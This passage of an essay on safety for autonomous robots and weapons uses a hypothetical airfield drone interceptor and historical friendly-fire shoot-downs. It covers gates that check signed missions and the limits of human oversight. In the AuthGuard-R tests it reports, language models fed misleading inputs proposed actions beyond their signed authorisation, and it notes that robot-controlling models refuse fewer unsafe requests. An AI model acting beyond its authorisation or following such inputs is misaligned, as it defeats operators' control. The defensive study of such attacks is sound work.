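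### The robot models of 2026

Later versions of ASIMOV include rules that are more like operating limits. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which adds videos and rules tied to a particular robot, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". *ARC* (2026) reports that no model tested reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot body. Models also understood danger better from text than from video, and small models that run on the robot scored lower than large ones in the cloud. An interceptor that must keep working when its link fails would need a small model on board.

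The July 2026 release added ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada says measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and requests human help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu report significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting people. The planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, halted a humanoid robot when a person was near and let it resume once the area was clear.

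Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, tells people not to use the robot models for safety-critical work in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. The airfield therefore could not let this model decide when to fire. Google DeepMind does not rely on the model's judgement alone either. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safeguards, none of which is perfect. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the physical safeguards include low-level systems for avoiding collisions.

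### What a question-answering score leaves untested

A model can give the right answer too late. Hansen and Xu tested how well the planning model finds the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was 91.3 per cent accurate, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. An intruder flying at 20 metres per second covers about 19 metres in that time.

A robot also makes many judgements in a row. A model that is right 87.7 per cent of the time will get ten independent judgements all right only 27 per cent of the time. A single accuracy figure also combines errors that an operator would treat very differently. A robot that wrongly refused 12 captures in 100 would score 88 per cent, as would one that wrongly permitted 12.

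Newer benchmarks cover part of this gap. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgements don't adequately show whether a model understands hazards and decides safely. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that follow a sequence of events. But *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) finds that tests of prudent decisions, including ASIMOV-Agentic, still don't include faults that occur at set times or disturbances during the task. Tests of timely safety responses use simulations and videos, and don't measure the whole delay on a real robot. A benchmark for the interceptor would have to cut its radio link mid-chase and measure how long the launcher stays armed.

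Earlier work found that language models refuse far fewer unsafe requests when they control a robot than when they answer in text. *LEASH* (2026) fits this pattern, with harm rates from 9.06 to 76.92 per cent across six models tested on its own benchmark for robots that plan and act by themselves. To reduce the harm, the paper adds a safety layer with three gates that share one safety policy with the planner. The shared policy prevents contradictions between the gates, but if it omits a hazard, all three may miss it.

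### A gate that checks signed missions

Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, treat the language model as an untrusted source of proposals. Their gate checks whether the operator authorised an action, and a separate gate checks whether it is physically safe. The robot acts only if both accept. An action can be safe but unauthorised, as when a delivery robot takes a package to the wrong room without harming anyone.

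Before the robot starts, software converts the operator's request into a structured mission. The mission names the robot and lists the permitted actions, objects and regions, along with numerical limits, an expiry time and conditions such as a minimum battery level. The operator checks the mission and signs it digitally. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the mission.

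For every action that the model proposes, the gate then

1. verifies the signature and the certificate of the person who signed;
2. checks that the mission has not expired and that nobody has revoked or already completed it;
3. checks that the mission names this robot;
4. compares the action with the mission's permissions and limits, given the robot's current state;
5. checks that enough people have approved the action, if it is a high-risk one;
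6. records the decision in a log that reveals later changes.

If a check fails, the gate refuses the action and returns a reason. If only an approval is missing, it requests one. The gate also refuses the action if an internal error occurs. It records where each piece of information came from, so text captured by the camera can inform the model's plan but cannot change the mission. Changing the mission requires a new signature.

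Refusing everything could strand a robot in a dangerous place, so Chepuri and Srivastava approve a few emergency actions in advance, under narrow conditions. Their examples are stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking for help. The airfield would have to adapt this list. An interceptor carrying a drone above a mechanic must not release the line, and it must still be able to land after its mission expires at 05:00.

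Chepuri and Srivastava gave two language models misleading inputs designed to change a signed mission. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of 120. The gate rejected all 109 proposals. A separate test used 11 unauthorised but harmless actions that were meant to pass the safety gate, and all 11 did. With both gates in place, the robot's software rejected all 11 and accepted seven legitimate actions.

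The 109 rejections are good evidence that the gate's decision does not depend on how easily a model can be misled. They are weaker evidence of how the gate would perform in use. With only seven legitimate actions tested, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as 35 per cent even with none observed. Chepuri and Srivastava have also not yet connected the gate to a simulator or a robot's control software.

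Such a gate cannot enforce a condition that is missing from the mission. In one early trial, the robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but nobody had encoded that condition. The gate therefore accepted an unjustified return. It rejected the same action once the condition was added. Like the airfield's other checks, the gate also depends on correct measurements.

### The airfield's rule as a prompt

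Written for a language model, the airfield's rule might read:

> You control an interceptor drone. Keep the runway clear of intruding drones. Fire the net only inside the fence, from 22:00 to 05:00, at uncrewed aircraft under 25 kg, and at most three times a night. Warn the intruder first. Fire only if it ignores the warning and no milder measure would work. Do not fire if the chance of injuring a person exceeds 1 in 10,000. If you are not allowed to fire, break off and fly to the holding area. Disarm and land on command, after 30 seconds without a radio link, or when your position error exceeds 10 metres.

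A model can explain every sentence of this prompt correctly and still lack the means to apply it.

| Clause | What should apply it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | Code | It needs a comparison of coordinates several times a second |
| Hours | Code | The model has no reliable clock of its own |
| Three engagements | Code | A counter in permanent memory survives a restart |
| Uncrewed, under 25 kg | Code, with an image classifier and a size estimate | Engineers can measure the error of each |
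| Warning ignored | Code and model | Code records the warning, and the model interprets the intruder's response |
| Nothing milder would do | Model, after code has tried a minimum list | The useful alternatives depend on the scene |
| 1 in 10,000 | Code, with a tested estimator | A probability that a model states in words need not match observed frequencies |
| Command, lost link, position error | Code on a separate circuit | It must work when the model has frozen |

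Some rules can't depend on the model, and the clause about the lost link is the clearest example. If the model runs in a distant data centre, losing the link also cuts the robot off from the model, so the model can't carry out the instruction to land.

"Nothing milder would do" is different because no operator can list every milder alternative. Suppose the camera shows a survey company's name on the intruding drone. A model could suggest phoning the company, a step that is not on the airfield's minimum list. But anyone can paint a name on a drone, so the operator should let such a suggestion delay a capture only for a fixed time. A model will also answer a question about a vague legal term such as "excessive", but its answer doesn't make the term more precise.

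### How to divide the work

The argument for leaving the whole rule to a model is that it can cover situations nobody listed. Sermanet and colleagues point out that common-sense limits, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove, are too numerous to write down, and that people can easily read and revise a constitution. But even with their best constitutions, more than one judgement in ten disagreed with people's, and the models in the AuthGuard-R trials followed misleading inputs 45 per cent of the time. These error rates are far too high for a robot with a permitted injury risk of 1 in 10,000.

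Code gives the same answer whichever model proposes the action, and engineers can inspect the code. But it covers only what somebody thought to include, as the missing battery condition showed. With code alone, "nothing milder would do" would mean only that the airfield's four listed alternatives had failed.

The airfield can combine the two by requiring the agreement of both before the net is fired:

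*permit = all coded conditions are true ∧ the model finds no milder option*

The model can then prevent a capture but can't authorise one that the code forbids. Suppose that 30 of 100 intruders remain after the warning and the 20-second wait, and that an unlisted milder option would work for 10 of them. The code alone would permit 30 captures, 10 of them needless. If the model misjudges 12 per cent of both the needless and the necessary captures, it prevents about nine needless ones but also blocks two or three necessary ones. That trade-off is good when the runway is empty but poor when an airliner is about to land, so the operator may want to suspend the model's veto during landings and keep all the coded conditions in force.

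The model's answer also has to expire, for example after two seconds, because the scene may change while the interceptor closes in. If no fresh answer arrives in time, the interceptor does not fire its net.

The model's veto must apply only to engagements. If the model could also veto disarming or landing, one wrong answer might keep an interceptor with a failing battery in the air.

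## Ambiguous situations in which a rule gives the wrong answer

Coded conditions and language models don't help much if the robot misunderstands what it sees. On 28 September 2025, soldiers at Borris, a shooting range in Denmark, fired 43 shots at what they believed was an unidentified drone. *‘They just shot at a plane’* (sUAS News, 2026) describes evidence that it may have been a passenger plane. The soldiers had to answer the fourth question on the airfield's list, whether the intruder was uncrewed.

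### Four sources of ambiguity

The simplest source of ambiguity is unclear perception. Fog may hide whether an intruder carries a pilot, but the question has a definite answer, and the robot can get closer to it by taking more measurements. If each camera image gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority answer from three images is right 90 per cent of the time, and from eleven images 99 per cent.

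A term with open texture has clear cases, but also borderline cases that its definition doesn't settle. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule banning vehicles from a park, which clearly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates. "Hostile" and "surrendering" also have open texture. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands is surrendering, but people may disagree about one who waves a white cloth while walking back towards his own lines.

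More data may not help with such terms. Suppose an intruder at the airfield responds to the warning by stopping and hovering. The camera shows this clearly, yet of 100 people who watch the recording, 55 think the intruder ignored the warning and 45 think it obeyed. Asking 10,000 people would reduce the margin of error from about ten percentage points to one, but would only measure the disagreement more precisely. The operator has to decide what counts as ignoring a warning, for example by stating that an intruder has ignored it unless it moves at least 50 metres further from the runway within 20 seconds. Even this definition has borderline cases, such as a drone with an empty battery that lands where it is.

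A system can also face a situation unlike those it was built for. A powered paraglider, whose pilot hangs below a fabric wing, might drift over the fence when the classifier has been trained only on drones, birds and aeroplanes. More data helps only if somebody thinks to record paragliders.

An opponent can deliberately give a robot false evidence. For example, an intruder might transmit the identification code of the airfield's own survey drone. Repeating the measurement would not correct the error, because the interceptor would receive the same false code each time.

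### USS Vincennes, 1988

The best-documented mistakes come from air defence, where crews depend on automated systems for most of what they know about a target. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The rules allowed ships to fire in self-defence at an aircraft that showed hostile intent, without waiting for it to attack.

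The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew came to believe that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* notes that the airliner was broadcasting the code of a commercial flight. One operator nevertheless reported a military code, which had probably come from another aircraft, on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Others reported that the approaching aircraft was descending, although the ship's recordings show it was climbing.

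The American ships sent warnings, but the airliner did not respond. According to the case study, the pilot could have mistaken all but one of them for warnings to another aircraft. USS Sides, another American ship, sent the one clear warning about 40 seconds before the launch. Similarly, a pilot who never understood that a warning was for him could meet the airfield's condition that the intruder "has ignored" a warning. The operator should therefore require some evidence that the intruder can receive the warning.

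Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. The ship's sensors had measured the airliner's height correctly, so the error arose somewhere between the displays and the captain. Navy investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack interpret new information to fit that expectation. Another explanation is that the ship's system had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the American aircraft's height instead of the airliner's.

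### The Patriot shoot-downs, 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and shows the results to its crew as icons on a screen. On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both people aboard.

The battery's rules allowed it to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the screen showed the symbol for such a missile coming straight at the battery. The battery then queried the aircraft through identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft answer a coded radio signal, but the Tornado did not answer. The contact now met every criterion for a missile, and the crew fired. The ministry found that the crew had followed their rules.

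Caplin (2004), the British minister who announced the findings, listed contributing causes including the aircraft's failed IFF, the wide criteria for missiles and rules of engagement that were "not sufficiently robust". FlightGlobal reported that the IFF had probably lost power but seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally. The missile criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

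The battery was also working alone, because parts of its communications system were still on their way to the Gulf, according to FlightGlobal. People still decided to fire, although reports call this way of working "autonomous mode". With working communications, they would have known that the Tornado was one of a pair and that the other aircraft's IFF worked. According to an analysis published by The Cove, they would then have been more likely to overrule the computer. Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, adds that a deliberate pause could have given the system time to classify the aircraft correctly.

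A second Patriot error killed US Navy pilot Nathan White on 2 April 2003 as he was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). In a third incident, a Patriot system tracked an American fighter by mistake, and the fighter bombed a radar in response. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion. On those figures, two of the 11 objects they shot down, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft.

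The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot system's performance. According to a summary of its report described by SpaceNews, the board found that the system had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as calling the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise".

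### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Shortly before midnight universal time on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F jets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, but its two crew members ejected and survived. The other missile narrowly missed. The Navy published its investigation on 4 December 2025.

The strike group used "command by negation", which lets a subordinate act unless a superior forbids it. Shukla reports that the Gettysburg announced its first engagement over the radio and fired in self-defence. It fired again about 40 seconds later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the officer who could have stopped the ship gave no order to do so for almost five minutes, which makes a veto of little use when a ship can fire again in about 40 seconds.

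The crew took the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, which Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing that evening. Air Force Times reports that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. They labelled the two jets "unknown". According to Shukla, the ship's IFF had been failing for weeks. It averaged 11 faults a day in the last week and had five in the last five hours. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over without knowing about the fault. Link 16, a data network that shares the positions of friendly aircraft, had also failed repeatedly.

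An aircraft's silence means something different when the ship's own equipment is faulty. Suppose, with invented figures, that 98 of every 100 contacts are friendly jets and two are missiles, which never answer. If 1 per cent of the jets fail to answer, the share of silent contacts that are missiles is

*2 / (2 + 0.98) ≈ 0.67*

If a fault on the ship hides the answers of 30 per cent of the jets, the share falls to

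*2 / (2 + 29.4) ≈ 0.06*

A robot that treats a missing reply as evidence should therefore monitor its own receiver and give silence less weight when the receiver is unreliable. A fault in the receiver should also trigger a fallback.

Other evidence indicated that the jets were friendly. Shukla reports that the first was flying at 300 knots, had descended to 2,000 feet and had checked in with the carrier for landing. The captain nevertheless decided to shoot. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, the investigation called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". It also concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting.

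U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the mistake to insufficient joint training, weak cohesion and crew members who did not challenge the decision forcefully. It does not mention the faulty equipment. More training could have made the crew more suspicious of an "unknown" label, but they also needed to know that the IFF had failed.

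### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system indicates, or fails to indicate, without checking it. The Patriot crew accepted a wrong symbol. Investigators found that the Gettysburg crew had an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, so the crew took the absence of a friendly signal as evidence that a contact was not friendly. The Vincennes case differs because the equipment correctly measured the airliner's climb, but people reported a descent.

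Putting a person between a classifier and a weapon therefore adds less protection than it seems to. Suppose the airfield's classifier mistakes a crewed aircraft for a drone 1 time in 1,000, and the operator must approve every capture. If she catches 90 per cent of these mistakes, a wrong capture gets through 1 time in 10,000. If she has learned to trust the classifier and catches only 20 per cent, one gets through 1 time in 1,250, which is close to the rate with no operator.

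She can check the classifier properly only if she has different evidence and time to use it. The console could show her the camera image before the classifier's label, so she forms her own view first. It should also show "no reply", "receiver faulty" and "no query sent" separately instead of grouping them under a single label such as "unknown". The operator can test her attention by occasionally having a colleague insert a false label while the launcher is disarmed.

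### Mistaken identity in 2026

On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian missile and drone attacks. All six crew members ejected safely, according to JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says*. US Central Command first attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Later reports, recounted in Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*, blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot who had fired three missiles.

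Officials had not publicly confirmed that account when Ryan wrote *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that Congressional Research Service figures list the three jets as losses to friendly fire. Without a published investigation, outsiders cannot tell whether the pilot misread his sensors, had the wrong information about friendly flights or broke his rules.

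Militarnyi's *Russian Mi-8 Lost on October 1 After Being Shot Down* (2026) reported that a Russian Su-35 fighter shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter in the Voronezh region on 1 October. The incident shows that air forces still struggle to tell friend from foe in fighting that involves many drones, though it doesn't show how often autonomous weapons would make such mistakes.

### How a system can notice the unfamiliar

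A robot can ask its operator about an unfamiliar object if it notices that the object is unfamiliar. One method measures how far the object lies from the examples the system learned from:

*distance = √( ((x₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((x₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + … )*

Here each *x* is a measured feature, *μ* is its average among the training examples and *σ* is its standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies. A fuller version also allows for features that vary together.

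Suppose the drones in the airfield's training set average 0.6 metres across, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and fly at an average of 15 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 5. The interceptor refers anything more than 4 standard deviations from these averages to its operator. A paraglider 8 metres across, flying at 12 metres per second, is about 49 standard deviations away, so the interceptor refers it to the operator.

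Now suppose the only sensor is a camera, and the software assumes that the object is 120 metres away. A light aircraft 10 metres across, at a distance of 2,000 metres, fills the same angle as a 0.6-metre drone at 120 metres. If the aircraft crosses the view at 60 metres per second, it appears to move at 3.6 metres per second. Its calculated distance from the training examples is then only about 2.3, so the interceptor treats it as a familiar, slow drone. The camera's measurements don't capture how different the aircraft is from the training examples, but a radar that measured range would reveal it.

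The same thing can happen inside a neural network. A network trained to separate drones from birds keeps the features that help with that task and may discard the one that would distinguish a paraglider. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2018 that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on. A designer who used likelihood to measure familiarity would have wrongly judged the house numbers more familiar.

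Designers can also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This works when the networks classify a new object differently, but networks trained on the same recordings can have the same gaps and give the same wrong answer. Physical checks are a useful addition because they don't depend on the networks' training. For example, an object that climbs faster than any drone of its estimated size is probably not a drone of that size.

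Scores for these methods depend on which unfamiliar objects the testers chose, so by themselves they are weak evidence of how well the methods would work at an airfield. A detector may recognise every balloon in its test and still miss every paraglider. As with the failure detector for two-armed robots, engineers can use normal recordings to limit false alarms but not misses.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 involves an unfamiliar object, and the detector flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar objects and 5 per cent of ordinary ones. In 100,000 encounters, it flags 95 unfamiliar objects and 4,995 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are real. An operator who answers about 50 false alarms for every real one may begin to approve captures without looking, which brings automation bias back.

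A deceiver can avoid the detector entirely by giving his drone the size, speed and code of something the interceptor readily recognizes. To guard against this, the airfield needs to check for something he can't easily imitate, such as a coded reply that changes with every query.

### Could robots obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, thinks robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, the philosopher Peter Asaro and Human Rights Watch disagree. Their dispute concerns several separate premises, some with much better evidence than others.

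Arkin begins by pointing out that soldiers commit crimes out of anger or revenge, shoot out of fear and see what they expect to see. He has used the Vincennes as an example of the last problem. The case fits, because software that read the airliner's height directly would have detected that it was climbing. Human Rights Watch replies that emotions also restrain soldiers. It imagines a mother running after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person may recognise her fear and the children's game, while a machine may register only two armed people and a third running towards it. Arkin's governor would not protect the family if the software had already classified them as attackers.

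His next premise is that a robot need not protect itself, so it can wait for better evidence even if it risks being destroyed. The Tornado case partly supports this, since a pause might have saved the aircraft. But a Patriot battery has a crew, and the Gettysburg carried hundreds of sailors and helped to defend a carrier. The premise therefore justifies waiting only when the delay puts nobody else in danger.

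Critics mainly object to the premise that a robot could recognise lawful targets. Sharkey argues that no available sensor or program can reliably tell civilians from combatants. The law defines civilians as people who are not combatants, which gives a programmer no list of features to look for. Civilians also lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Arkin answers that he has in mind narrow missions, such as countering snipers, in which robots work beside soldiers. He also compares the robots with how soldiers actually behave rather than with perfect conduct.

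Both answers are reasonable, but a narrow mission isn't enough. The Patriot crew's rule covered only one type of weapon, and a jet still met the criteria. A narrow mission helps when the criteria match what is likely to appear in that place, and the British board found that the Patriot's criteria did not.

Proportionality requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and Sharkey points out that there is no agreed measure for doing so. Asaro argues that the law requires a person to make this judgement and answer for it, so better software would not solve the problem. Arkin's governor includes human judgement through a table that people fill in before the mission, but those people have not seen the taxi or the hospital. If "excessive" has open texture, the table applies their earlier decision instead of finding the right answer, which may be acceptable for cases they foresaw.

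Arkin has called for a moratorium while researchers find out whether robots can meet his standard, and has said he could accept a ban if they can't. The critics want binding prohibitions now. The shoot-downs support neither position fully. A person decided to fire at the airliner, the Tornado and the F/A-18F, so these cases don't show that a robot would have done worse. But a robot connected to the same failing IFF would have lacked the same information. Air Force Times reports that the strike group's first sign of trouble came when its military lawyer noticed friendly tracks on the display, and that a voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us," a call that software reading only its approved data feeds would have missed.

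*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) defends human judgement while describing a case in which the author's own judgement failed. Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in a long battle in Afghanistan in August 2009 when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was approaching. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between sources might have helped, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision, because "some problems are not data problems".

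Ramos is right about open texture, though his own mistake seems to have been one of perception, which better data might have corrected. He also allows that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean and structured airspace. Yet the mistakes involving the Vincennes, the Gettysburg and the Patriot batteries all happened in the air or at sea. An aircraft is easy to detect in a clear sky, but detecting it isn't enough to tell who is flying it.

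### One flaw in every copy

Even if robots made fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, many robots could fail at once. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that every copy of a weapon may contain the same flaw. He warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

Suppose 40 airfields each encounter the same new type of light aircraft. If each has a human guard with an independent 5 per cent chance of mistaking it for a drone, there will be two mistakes on average, and ten or more are extremely unlikely. If all 40 use the same software, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the software always makes this mistake, the average is still two, but the likely outcomes are none or 40. A second copy of the software at an airfield would add no protection, because it would make the same mistakes as the first.

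People who share training and equipment can also make the same mistake. In TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a Navy officer says the IFF problem the Gettysburg's crew had existed "across the board" and not just on cruisers. Another officer said the Navy had invested more than $55 million in correcting such deficiencies since the incident. Identical software has the advantage that a single correction can repair every copy.

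The damage a flaw does depends on how long people take to intervene. Scharre distinguishes a system that waits for approval before each action from one that continues until somebody stops it. A person can halt the first before it causes harm, but the second could in the worst case continue until it runs out of ammunition. Even with a limit of three captures each, 40 interceptors with the same flaw could make 120 captures in a night.

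The operators can reduce this number by sharing a stop signal. If an interceptor captures an object that turns out not to be a permitted target, every interceptor with the same software should hold fire until engineers find the cause. New software should also run at one or two airfields first. Neither measure helps if an attacker shows the same kind of deceptive drone to all 40 airfields in the same minute, so some airfields should use a classifier from a different developer, trained on different recordings.

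### When in doubt, do not engage

The airfield's rule is to hold fire when in doubt, but air defence has often done the opposite. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989), aircraft had for years been required to prove that they were friendly, and any that failed would almost certainly be attacked. For people on the ground, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian.

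Holding fire can also get people killed. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship had not fired. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark report* records that the captain knew of the aircraft about an hour before the attack, when it was about 200 nautical miles away. The crew had time to identify it as Iraqi but did not treat it as a threat. In Kuwait, an Iranian drone killed six American service members on the Sunday before the three F-15Es were lost, according to Zee News. A pilot who held his fire at every uncertain contact would have let some of these drones through.

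A simple calculation shows when the default becomes costly. If *L* is the number of people who die when the robot fails to stop a real attack, and *W* is the number who die when it fires at an innocent aircraft, firing saves lives on average only when the probability of an attack exceeds

*W / (W + L)*

| Aircraft the robot may hit by mistake | *W* | *L* | Firing saves lives above |
|---|---|---|---|
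| An airliner like Flight 655 | 290 | 37 | 89 per cent |
| A jet with two crew | 2 | 37 | 5 per cent |
| Any crewed aircraft, with nobody at risk from waiting | 2 or more | 0 | Never |

The value of 37 is the number of sailors killed on the USS Stark. In the invented example with faulty IFF, 6 per cent of silent contacts were missiles, so the second line implies, on this calculation alone, that the ship should fire at a contact that is 94 per cent likely to be friendly. The calculation omits the contact's speed and height, as well as the option of asking the carrier, which takes seconds. A machine that applied only the formula would shoot down many friendly jets to stop a few missiles, and pilots would soon refuse to fly near it.

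Neither firing nor holding fire is the right default in every uncertain situation. Where people would die if the robot waited, the operator can let it fire without complete certainty at a narrow class of objects that cannot have anyone on board, such as a warhead falling at several times the speed of sound. This class must be narrower than the Patriot's was, with criteria based on the weapons the opponent actually has. For everything else, the robot should hold fire and ask a person who has other sources of information.

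An opponent can exploit either default. If the robot holds fire when in doubt, the opponent can make his drone transmit a civilian code. If it fires when in doubt, he can jam the replies from friendly aircraft so that the robot shoots those aircraft down. The operator should therefore not let the robot switch between defaults based on signals that an opponent can create.

The airfield can keep its default because, as with a lost radio link, it can keep aircraft off the runway. If an airliner is about to land, the control tower can tell the pilot to climb away and try again, giving the interceptor several minutes to find out whether anyone is aboard the intruder.
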